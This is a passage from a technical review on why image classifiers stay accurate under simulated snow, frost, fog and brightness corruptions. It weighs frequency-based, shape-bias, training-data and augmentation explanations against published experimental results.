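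However, the whitening pushes pale areas past the maximum brightness. At severity 5, any grey area brighter than about 0.63 turns pure white even before the filter adds snowflakes. The leg still stands out against the grass, but blades of grass, pale fur and a white tail tip lose their edges. The flakes then add streaks that aren't part of the original scene, and a streak across the leg can hide part of its outline.

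The frost filter adds a photograph of ice to the image, which brings in new edges. On ImageNet-C, from severity 3 upward, the ice is given at least as much weight as the original picture, so a sharp crack in the ice can easily make a stronger edge than the outline of an animal's ear. These extra edges may be why frost is the most damaging of the four weather filters for the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-C, although the ice is given less weight than the picture there.

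Even the brightness filter removes some edges. At severity 5, it raises the highest channel to 1 in every pixel where that channel is already 0.5 or more, so a mid-grey rock and a white one become the same white. The boundary between an orange coat and a white rock remains because the coat keeps its saturation. In bright parts of a picture, this filter therefore preserves colour better than structure.

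### Image frequencies

A more general account of weather and noise is based on how finely a corruption varies across the picture, rather than on shape or colour. Any picture can be written as a sum of striped patterns, or waves, of different widths, directions and strengths. Broad stripes have a low frequency and fine ones a high frequency. A pale sky above dark ground is mostly low frequency, fur is mostly high frequency, and a sharp edge contains both. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave, and these strengths make up the picture's spectrum.

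Low frequencies dominate natural photographs. According to *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), each doubling of frequency in CIFAR-10 images cuts the strength of the waves to about a quarter. A corruption that changes all frequencies equally therefore affects the high ones most, relative to their strength in the original image.

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies each corruption in CIFAR-10-C changes. They subtracted the original image from its corrupted version at severity 3, calculated the spectrum of the difference, and averaged it over the images. Gaussian noise was spread evenly over the frequencies, while fog and contrast changes were concentrated in the low ones. Blur counts as fairly high-frequency on this measure because it changes fine detail.

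They then tested which frequencies cause a network to make errors. They added a single wave to each test image, always at the same overall strength, and recorded the network's error rate. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the results in a square chart called a Fourier heat map, which has the lowest frequencies in the middle and shows the error rate as colour. On CIFAR-10, each point is an average over 1,000 images, and the wave changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the full range.

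Changes at all but the lowest frequencies caused many errors in the network trained on ordinary images, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This suggests that such networks do better in fog than under noise because fog mostly changes the low frequencies, which they tolerate, while noise changes all frequencies. The networks would not need to recognise shapes for this to happen.

The heat maps are an imperfect substitute for fog. Yin and colleagues perturbed the three colour channels independently, so their waves could tint the picture as well as lighten and darken it, whereas fog adds the same amount to every channel. The waves also keep the original picture's contrast, whereas fog reduces it.

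### Snow, frost and brightness on the same scale

Fog is the clearest low-frequency case. To compare it with the other kinds of weather, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, gave each corruption in CIFAR-10-C a single score. If M₁ to Mₗ are the strengths along one row or column of the spectrum, from the lowest frequency to the highest, the score is

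$$B = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

with α falling in equal steps from 1 to −1. In other words, it multiplies the strengths of the low frequencies and divides by those of the high ones, and the two ends count most. For a whole picture, the scores of all rows and columns are added up. A higher score means more low-frequency change, but the units have no natural meaning. The accuracies are for an 18-layer ResNet, averaged over the five severities; on clean images it scored 93.1%.

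| Corruption | Low-frequency score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.85 | 86.2% |
| Contrast | 12.14 | 75.1% |
| Brightness | 12.01 | 91.6% |
| Snow | 11.53 | 79.5% |
| Frost | 10.61 | 75.4% |
| JPEG compression | 6.51 | 77.8% |
| Shot noise | 3.68 | 59.6% |
| Impulse noise | 3.63 | 56.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 3.62 | 48.7% |

All four weather corruptions are near the low-frequency end and all the noise corruptions are near the high-frequency end, so the score separates the two groups. It is much worse at predicting accuracy within each group. Contrast changes have almost the same score as brightness changes but lower the network's accuracy by 16 points more, and JPEG compression has a far lower score than frost or contrast but lowers accuracy less than either.

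Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found a similar division on ImageNet-C. Noise and blur made a larger share of their changes in the high frequencies than fog, frost, brightness and contrast did.

Snow is harder to place. It has a low-frequency part, the whitening, and a high-frequency part, the flakes. Yin and colleagues' accuracies suggest that the flakes matter a good deal. They made two networks rely more on low frequencies, one by training it with Gaussian noise and the other by fitting a filter that removed fine detail from its input. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities:

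| Test images | Ordinary network | Trained with noise | Fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |

Both networks did better in snow, as they did under noise, but they should have done worse if snow were a low-frequency corruption like fog. Chan and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a network to respond less to high frequencies. Its accuracy rose by 5.6 points under Gaussian noise, 3.6 in frost and 1.5 in snow, but by only 0.4 in fog, and it fell slightly under brightness. Frost and snow thus behave like mixtures of fog and noise, which fits an algorithm that adds cracks and flakes to the image, and averaging all the "weather" results together hides how they differ from fog.

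### Training on noise with fog's spectrum

If frequency were the whole story, a network that learned to tolerate fog's frequencies should do well in fog. Yin and colleagues tested this when they trained a network on noise matched to fog, which they call fog noise. They gave every wave a random strength, with a typical size equal to fog's at that frequency:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

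Here U is a single wave and σ is its typical strength in fog at severity 3. Unlike fog, the result doesn't form a cloud.

Training with fog noise made the network more tolerant of low-frequency waves, as its heat map showed, but lowered its accuracy in fog at every severity. It scored 90.9% at severity 1 and 46.3% in the densest fog. Tolerating fog's frequencies one at a time is therefore not enough to make a network accurate in fog.

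Yin and colleagues suggest that the cause is an asymmetry in natural images, which have most of their content in the low frequencies. A network can therefore learn to ignore the high frequencies without losing much of what it needs, but not the low ones. The researchers point out that accuracy falls much faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* makes the related point that a filter that blocked fog's frequencies would also block legitimate parts of the picture.

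The fog formula suggests a second reason. When the highest value in the picture is 1, the change that fog makes to a pixel is

$$x' - x = \frac{c}{1+c}\,(p - x)$$

Fog adds the cloud p to an image and subtracts a fraction of each pixel's original value, which lowers the contrast. Because photographs are mostly low-frequency, this subtraction adds to the low-frequency part of the change. Fog noise has the same spectrum as the change but doesn't lower the contrast, so a network trained on it gets no practice with faint edges.

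Later work by Saikia and colleagues fits this explanation. They took a network already trained on varied distortions and trained it further on pictures with altered contrast. The network improved on fog, frost and brightness, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. They present this as a counterexample to the idea that low-frequency training doesn't help against low-frequency corruptions. The network also improved on some kinds of noise and got worse on blur, so the benefit only partly followed frequency. Contrast is one of the 15 benchmark corruptions, but that doesn't explain the gains on fog and frost.

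Removing only the very lowest frequencies can also help. Yin and colleagues fitted a ResNet-50 with such a filter, and it scored 64.6% in fog on ImageNet-C, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It lost only about a percentage point on clean images. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 88.1%.

### Where the frequency account runs out

The frequencies that a network tolerates depend on the data it was trained on. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured how strongly small changes at each frequency affect a network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and networks trained on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range, with a peak in the middle. Networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of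 photographed house numbers, were most sensitive to low frequencies, so natural training does not always make networks tolerate low frequencies.

They also trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes, with an extra penalty that pushed each network towards certain frequencies. Another network underwent adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes chosen to fool it, and this also makes a network rely on low frequencies. These are some of their accuracies at severity 2:

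| Network | Clean | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 46.8% | 51.7% | 44.6% | 79.8% |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 83.8% | 54.2% | 58.6% | 46.7% | 79.6% |
| Pushed towards all frequencies | 88.5% | 58.2% | 63.5% | 59.7% | 84.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 81.8% | 50.3% | 47.8% | 13.7% | 79.0% |

Two networks that relied on low frequencies fared differently in fog, although on the simple account both should have done worse than the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network did do worse, getting only about one foggy image in seven right, but the network pushed towards low frequencies by the penalty did slightly better than the ordinary one. The network that used all frequencies did best in all four kinds of weather, perhaps because it could still use whichever frequencies the weather left intact.

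Fog can also greatly reduce accuracy on images of textures, even when it has little effect on accuracy for ordinary object photographs. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces. Fog at severity 1 cut accuracy by up to 70%, while a network trained on the object photographs in CIFAR-10 lost very little. They found that the texture networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry background features such as shading, although finer patterns were more informative. Removing those low frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%, but it stayed well below accuracy on clean images because fog also damages fine detail.

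The difference from CIFAR-10 may be smaller than it looks. The tissue, fabric and ground images were 224 pixels a side and the CIFAR-10 images 32. If Şirin and colleagues used the standard constants for each size, the larger images got fog of strength 1.5 and kept 40% of their contrast, while the smaller ones got fog of strength 0.2 and kept 83%. This problem doesn't affect the improvement they found after removing the lowest frequencies, because there they compared networks on the same task.

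Low frequencies carry both shape and colour, so even where frequency explains a network's accuracy in weather, we can't infer from it which of the two the network uses. Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on ImageNet pictures so heavily blurred that they looked like simple blobs of colour, and it still classified more than 30% of them correctly. Those blobs have positions and rough outlines as well as hues. Şirin and colleagues separated the two kinds of information in their tissue and ground images by splitting each picture into a brightness channel and two colour channels. Removing the lowest frequencies from only the brightness channel or only the colour channels did not stop the networks from depending on them.

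## The explanation from spatial structure

According to the explanation from spatial structure, models withstand snow, frost and fog because they recognise objects largely by their outlines, which stay readable in these conditions. Geirhos and colleagues write that noise, rain and snow easily distort local textures, but "the object shape remains relatively stable".

This is a causal claim, so we can test it in several ways. If we make a network use shape more and change nothing else, it should lose less accuracy in snow, frost and fog. The gain should be especially clear in fog, which makes outlines fainter but leaves them in place. Damaging spatial structure should also reduce a model's accuracy more than damaging colour does. Across many models, the ones that use shape most should be the most robust.

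### Training on repainted photographs

The best-known evidence comes from Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used to train a ResNet-50 to rely more on shape. They took the styles from a collection of about 79,000 paintings. To check that local texture was no longer enough to identify the class, they trained BagNets, networks that use only small patches of a picture and can't relate distant patches to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right label for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones.

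Their own distortion tests covered noise, contrast and filtering but not weather. The weather results come from ImageNet-C. These are the corruption errors of four ResNet-50s, where lower is better:

| Test images | Ordinary photographs | Repainted only | Both | Both, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three) | 81.3 | 72.2 | 67.0 | 76.8 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
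| Frost | 74.8 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| All 15 corruptions | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 73.8 |
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 60.2% | 74.6% | 76.7% |

Training on both kinds of picture lowered the error by 14 points for noise, but by only 10 for snow, 4 for frost and 1 for fog, and the error rose slightly for changes in brightness. Geirhos and colleagues list fog among 13 corruptions with "strong improvements", which overstates a gain of 1.4 points. The gains are largest for corruptions that add fine detail and smallest for fog and brightness, which mostly change the low frequencies. That pattern is better explained by the network learning to ignore fine clutter than by it learning to follow outlines, because fog leaves outlines in place.

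The network trained only on repainted photographs keeps more of its clean accuracy in snow, frost and fog than the ordinary network does. Its mean corruption error is still slightly higher, at 77.3 against 76.7, because its clean accuracy is 16 points lower, which raises the error. Converting the scores with AlexNet's error in snow, as before, shows that it keeps 63% of its clean accuracy in snow, while the ordinary network keeps 43%. In frost and fog the two have nearly the same accuracy, so the network trained on repainted photographs keeps a share about a quarter larger. Its poor brightness score also comes from its low clean accuracy, since it keeps 92% of that accuracy when brightness is changed and the ordinary network keeps 89%.

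Retained accuracy therefore supports the explanation better than corruption error does. But the 60% of clean images this network gets right are probably the easier ones, and snow may affect easy images less whatever the network has learned. Repainting makes texture useless, but it also shows the network each object in unfamiliar colours, contrasts and brushstrokes, and that variety could improve robustness by itself.

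### Spatial damage and colour damage in current models

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested the prediction about spatial and colour damage, though weather was not their main focus. They gave 11 vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families multiple-choice questions about altered pictures. They applied 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, such as greyscale, for a total of 133 settings. The averages below cover nine of the models, because the researchers report separately on two that reason at length before answering.

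On MMBench, a test of general picture understanding, the nine models answered about 88% of questions correctly with clean images. These are the points of accuracy they lost:

| Alteration | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 |
| Swapping the colour channels | 3.2 |
| Mild glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels | 8.1 |
| Inverting all brightness and colour values | 10.1 |
| Turning the picture upside down | 10.3 |
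| Strong elastic distortion | 23 to 29, depending on the model |
| Strong upsampling (enlarging the picture) | 26 to 34, depending on the model |

On MMBench, no kind of weather ranks among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models, at any strength. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect the fragility comes from the vision transformer inside most of the models, which may process a patch incorrectly when its contents have moved.

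Their tables give no separate MMBench losses for snow, frost or fog, but they list the five alterations that lowered each model's score most. Strong snow can't lower a model's score by more than the fifth alteration does, or it would be on the list itself. This upper limit ranges from under 6 points for the largest Qwen model to 12.7 for two of the InternVL models, and averages about 9.5. At the mildest strength, it is below 3 points for every model. Strong snow, frost or fog could therefore lower these models' scores by well over the 3.2 points they lose with greyscale. The only exact weather figures are for mild snow on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, where one InternVL model lost 1.5 points and one Qwen model lost 1.2.

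The results seem to support the explanation from spatial structure, since removing colour does little harm and distorting space does a lot. However, MMBench covers picture style, relations between objects and text in diagrams as well as object recognition. The models also get about 41% of the questions right without any picture. For some questions, the alteration changes the right answer. For example, a model that correctly names what is on the left of a mirrored picture will be marked wrong. Greyscale similarly interferes with questions about colour, so part of the 3.2 points may have nothing to do with recognising objects.

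The alterations also differ in strength, and nobody has matched them. Greyscale can do no more than remove all the colour, whereas a distortion can be made as strong as its designer likes. Upsampling a picture to six times its size doesn't by itself remove anything, so a loss of 30 points may mean that a later step crops the enlarged picture or shrinks it badly, leaving the models without part of the scene.

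Some of the results go against the explanation. Inverting a picture's pixel values leaves every edge in place, yet it lowers accuracy more than mild glass blur does and about as much as turning the picture upside down. Solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels, lowers accuracy by 5.6 points even at its mildest. Keeping the outlines is therefore not enough to preserve accuracy, though these results don't show that the models depend on hue, because both changes affect brightness as well as colour. In the Qwen models, the accuracy loss from glass blur also shrinks from 7.0 points at the mildest strength to 4.1 at the strongest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy falls as spatial damage grows.

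*VLM-RobustBench* also doesn't measure how much each model uses shape. It can show that colour matters little for these questions, but not that a model which used shape more would do better in snow.

### Raising shape preference without repainting

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested the causal claim in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They noticed that repainting the training pictures makes shape more useful than texture but also makes the pictures more varied. To separate these effects, they needed pictures without painted styles that could still train a classifier to rely on shape.

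The experiment used edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings that another network makes by tracing the contours in each photograph. An edge map of a fox keeps the animal's outline and the edges of its parts but has no fur, colour or brushwork. If shape is what makes a network robust, training on these drawings should help at least as much as training on repainted photographs.

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the ordinary one trained first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain these results, although they could explain the Stylized-ImageNet results. The researchers measured shape preference with 100 cue-conflict images and averaged accuracy over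 the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at all five severities.

| Altered training pictures | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

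The most robust network had one of the weaker preferences for shape. Training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 11 to 46, more than repainting did, but lowered accuracy under corruption by almost 3 points. Repainting raised that accuracy by 13 points. The network trained first on edge maps, with repainted photographs added later, had the strongest shape preference, but was 6 points less accurate under corruption than the one trained on repainted photographs without edge maps.

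A network that prefers shape when shape and texture disagree may not depend on shape otherwise, so Mummadi and colleagues also cut test images into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys an object's layout but keeps its texture. On images that every network had classified correctly when whole, the edge-map network got 28% right after shuffling and the network trained on repainted photographs got 36%. The edge-map network therefore both preferred shape when the cues disagreed and depended more on the layout of the whole object, but it was still less robust than the network trained on repainted photographs.

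The result holds for frost, where the ordinary network averaged 66.6% accuracy across the severities and the edge-map network averaged 61.0%. Mummadi and colleagues report the same general pattern across all 15 corruptions, and also with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. With ResNet-50, training on edge maps lowered accuracy under corruption from 58.0% to 52.2%, while training on repainted photographs raised it from 58.0% to 78.2%.

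They conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the stronger shape preference is "only a byproduct". The pictures that helped most still looked like photographs but varied widely in appearance. Styles taken from other photographs in the same 20 classes worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks already have features that work in frost. They kept the ordinary network's filters fixed and used frosted pictures to train only the numbers that scale and shift the signals between layers. Accuracy in frost rose from 66.6% to 81.0%. The network was now giving more weight to signals that frost leaves usable, though its filters hadn't learned anything new about shape. The edge-map network also improved, but only to 73.7%.

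The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that any increase in the use of shape makes a network robust, but some uses of shape may still help. A network that learns from thin contour lines may come to depend on crisp edges, and the frost filter adds crisp edges. A network that used an animal's rough proportions might do better. What a network learns from edge maps may also transfer poorly, because they are so unlike photographs, although the equal accuracies on clean images suggest that this did little harm there.

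### Which corruptions favour shape

An average over 15 corruptions can hide a benefit in some of them. Qiu, Kan and colleagues, in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, looked at each corruption separately, using ResNet-50s trained on 64 animal classes and 64 classes of man-made objects. To favour shape, they replaced about half the training pictures with edge maps or maps that pick out unrepeated detail. To favour texture, they replaced about half with pictures that had been cut into squares and reassembled in shuffled order.

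They then repeated the comparison with AugMix, a training method that pushes the network to give the same answer for randomly altered copies of the same picture. One version altered only brightness and colour values, which should favour shape because nothing in the picture moves. Another only shifted, sheared or rotated the picture, which should favour texture. The standard version did both.

| Test images | Edge maps (shape) | Shuffled squares (texture) | AugMix for shape | AugMix for texture | Standard AugMix |
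|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 39.5% | 28.3% | 47.6% | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| Frost | 46.4% | 33.9% | 58.3% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| Fog | 54.6% | 43.6% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| Brightness | 78.7% | 72.4% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% |
| Blur (average of four) | 42.2% | 44.9% | 48.7% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% | 64.4% | 69.6% | 68.4% |

The results from the first pair of networks are some of the best evidence for this explanation. The network trained for shape is more accurate than the other by 11 points in snow, 12.5 in frost and 11 in fog, but less accurate under all four kinds of blur and under elastic distortion. Qiu and colleagues point out that blur and elastic distortion change shape more than texture, so we should expect this pattern if each network depends on the cue it was trained to use.

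This seems to contradict Mummadi and colleagues, whose edge-map network did worse in frost than an ordinary network. But Qiu and colleagues compared theirs with a network trained on scrambled pictures. Both results could be right if edge maps help less than ordinary photographs but more than scrambled pictures.

The AugMix networks give weaker support. The shape version leads by only 2 points in snow, and the texture version leads by 2 points in fog. The shape version's large leads in frost and brightness could instead come from its training, which included changes in contrast and brightness similar to those the frost and brightness filters make. Standard AugMix, which doesn't favour either cue, is the best of the three by 5 points in snow and 7 in fog.

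How much shape helps also depends on the classes. Qiu and colleagues trained some networks only on shape pictures, such as edge maps, and others only on texture pictures, then tested each on corrupted versions of its own kind of picture. The shape networks were more accurate on man-made objects (34% to 19%), while the texture networks were slightly more accurate on animals (28% to 25%). A chair is easy to recognise from its outline, but a fox and a dog can have much the same outline and differ in their coats. A test set made up mostly of animals could therefore make shape look less useful in bad weather than one made up mostly of furniture.

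### Whether shape scores predict robustness

If relying on shape made models robust, shape scores should predict robustness across many models. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) compared 43 classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models. They made two versions of each test image. The shape version smooths colour along edges but hardly at all across them, which removes textures such as fur and grain but keeps the objects' boundaries. The texture version divides the image into 32 irregular cells and fills each one with a random piece of the same image.

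Write Q<sub>S</sub>, Q<sub>T</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> for a model's accuracy on the shape, texture and original images. Their robustness score is

$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

This score is high for models that can manage with either cue alone, and a preference for shape doesn't raise it. The researchers calculated a separate score for how far each model leans towards shape. They then ranked the models by each score and compared these rankings with the models' ranking by actual robustness. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation.

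| Score | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| R, accuracy on both cues | 0.951 |
| Accuracy on shape images alone | 0.887 |
| Shape preference in the cue-conflict test | 0.793 |
| Heinert and colleagues' own shape-leaning score | 0.707 |

Models that favour shape tend to be more robust, but the ability to use both cues predicts robustness better. Shape determines 53% of the relevant cue-conflict answers from FLAVA, a vision-language model, and 18% of those from ResNet-101, yet their average robustness is almost identical, at 0.666 and 0.665. The correlation of 0.951 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because R also measures accuracy on altered images, and a model that handles some alterations well will often handle others well.

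The corruptions in this comparison were noise, changes in contrast, scrambled wave positions and filters that remove coarse or fine detail. They didn't include snow, frost or fog, and the closest to weather was reduced contrast. The result may not carry over to other tasks either. When Heinert and colleagues tested segmentation models on street scenes, the score for leaning towards shape correlated with robustness more strongly than R did (0.672 versus 0.473).

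The 43 classifiers also differ in design and training data, so shape preference and robustness could correlate just because transformers happen to have more of both. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) ruled this out by comparing 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in how they were trained. Many of the correlations from earlier studies disappeared. Shape preference didn't predict performance across their whole range of tests, and models that preferred shape more strongly were less accurate on ordinary images. Adversarially trained models often followed a different trend from the rest, so a study that used mostly such models could find a relation that doesn't hold for other models.

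The study's robustness measure averages ImageNet-C with two other test sets, so an advantage limited to snow or fog would hardly show in it. Even so, the study makes it much harder to argue that a model will withstand corruption because it prefers shape. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on training networks to resist corruption, cites the study as evidence that several such assumptions don't hold.

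Two other papers from 2026 fit this more cautious view. Kim and colleagues applied a revised measure of shape and texture use to 32 ResNet-50s and found that the models with higher accuracy on ordinary images used both cues more. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) changed which cues a network uses in a new way, with event cameras, which record changes in brightness but not colour. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs while also pushing its answers towards those of a network trained on event-camera recordings of the same pictures.

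The resulting network preferred shape more than an ordinary ResNet-34 did and depended less on colour. On greyscale images, its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 64.6%, which is 93% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network's fell from 73.9% to 62.4%, or 84%. Kihara and colleagues call the shift towards shape a change in preference, because Burgert and colleagues had shown that a cue-conflict score doesn't establish reliance. Their network is close to the kind described in the explanation from spatial structure, since it uses edges more and colour less, but it wasn't more robust to every kind of corruption. Compared with the ordinary network, it kept more of its accuracy under heavy JPEG compression and less under heavy pixelation, which breaks smooth contours into blocks. Kihara and colleagues attribute the weakness under pixelation to the network's dependence on continuous edges. If they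 are right, such a network should have more trouble with frost than with a thin, smooth fog.

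## Explanations that do not depend on shape

A classifier could withstand snow, frost and fog without relying on shape. Its training pictures may have included plenty of bad weather, its developers may have altered the pictures in ways that resemble weather, or weather may disturb the signals inside the network less than noise does.

### Weather in the training photographs

CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, including snowy, foggy and overexposed ones. They can learn from these pictures what things look like in fog and use whichever cues work there, so they don't need a general ability to recognise things through fog.

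Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C has become a poor test of models trained on web pictures, because the training data already includes images like those in the test. LAION is a public collection of captioned web pictures that researchers use to train open copies of CLIP. When they searched it for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, Li and colleagues easily found pictures that looked like the corrupted test images, including the weather ones.

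They then designed LAION-C, a set of six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs with similar colours, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C, merging the classes into 16 broad groups such as "bird" and "boat". Scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C.

To estimate how unfamiliar each test set is, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An encoder, in this case one trained as part of CLIP, turns every picture in two collections into a list of numbers. FID compares the averages μ of these lists and their covariances Σ, which record how much the numbers vary and how they vary together:

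$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The distance is zero if both collections have the same average and covariance. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

This evidence is only correlational. The distance of 40 covers noise, blur and digital faults as well as weather, so LAION could be closer to some corruptions than to others. Scores would also level off if the models had become good at handling corruptions in general. Some of Li and colleagues' own results suggest this, because the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on the new distortions, which the models had probably never seen. Familiarity still helps a great deal, since further training on about 336,000 distorted pictures raised a large vision transformer's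 accuracy on the bent vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%.

Removing the suspect pictures and retraining the model is a better test. Two studies have done this for drawings and paintings, though neither tested weather. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, started with 200 million LAION pictures and removed every one that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet picture was. For a test set of sketches, they removed 8.3 million pictures, and CLIP's accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches.

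The following year, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that even the most heavily pruned collection still contained some 11 million drawings, paintings and graphics. They trained a classifier to tell such pictures from photographs, and kept only 57 million images that it confidently identified as photographs. These are the average accuracies of CLIP models trained on different sets of 57 million pictures:

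| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with drawings and paintings | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The two studies are consistent if a model needs training pictures in roughly the same style as the test images but not close matches to them. That would explain why removing the close matches does little harm, while removing the whole style nearly halves accuracy. If the same is true of weather, much of a web-trained model's accuracy in fog would come from training on foggy photographs in general.

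A similar experiment for weather would remove every snowy, frosted, foggy or overexposed photograph from LAION and retrain CLIP. If accuracy on such images barely fell, having seen them in training would be a poor explanation for CLIP's robustness. This would be harder than the experiment with drawings, because a classifier used to filter the photographs would miss thin haze. Removing snow would also remove many photographs of skis and Arctic foxes, so a fair comparison would be with a second model, retrained after removing equal numbers of clear photographs of the same things.

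Researchers have done the reverse experiment, adding bad weather to the training data, for driving scenes and drone detection, though not for image classification. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) compares models trained on clear street photographs plus real photographs of one difficult condition. Training data from each condition helped most in that condition, except that photographs of snow and rain helped more in fog than foggy photographs did. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained on both clear and foggy pictures coped with thicker fog but did slightly worse in clear skies, and it still failed once visibility was poor enough. Training on bad weather therefore helps, though it doesn't always have to be the same kind of weather the model is tested on.

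Web-scale training can't explain why smaller models withstand weather. The WideResNet-28-10 that averages 90% accuracy in simulated fog learned from only the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10.

### Random changes during training

Developers usually train classifiers on randomly altered copies of their pictures, a technique called augmentation. Some of these alterations, such as changes in brightness, contrast and colour, can look a lot like the effects of weather. A network that has learned to label a washed-out picture of a fox may also label a fox in fog correctly.

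Researchers normally leave the benchmark's own corruptions out of training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) argues that this precaution is too weak, because other alterations can have nearly the same effect. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays did much better under motion blur, while networks trained on colour changes did no better than usual.

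To measure this resemblance, they start with a network trained on CIFAR-10 without the extra alterations. Write g(x) for the signals in its last hidden layer when it processes picture x. They describe an alteration t by the average change it makes to these signals over 100 pictures:

$$f(t) = \text{mean}_x\left[\,g(t(x)) - g(x)\,\right]$$

They then draw 100,000 random alterations from an augmentation scheme and find the one whose effect is closest to the average effect of the corruption. If A is the set of sampled alterations and f̄ the corruption's average effect, their minimal sample distance is

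$$d = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar{f} \rVert$$

Using the closest alteration makes sense if a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues tested this by training networks on pictures that had either impulse noise or motion blur, and varied the proportion of each. Error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had that noise. An augmentation scheme that only occasionally produces something like fog could therefore help a network classify foggy pictures.

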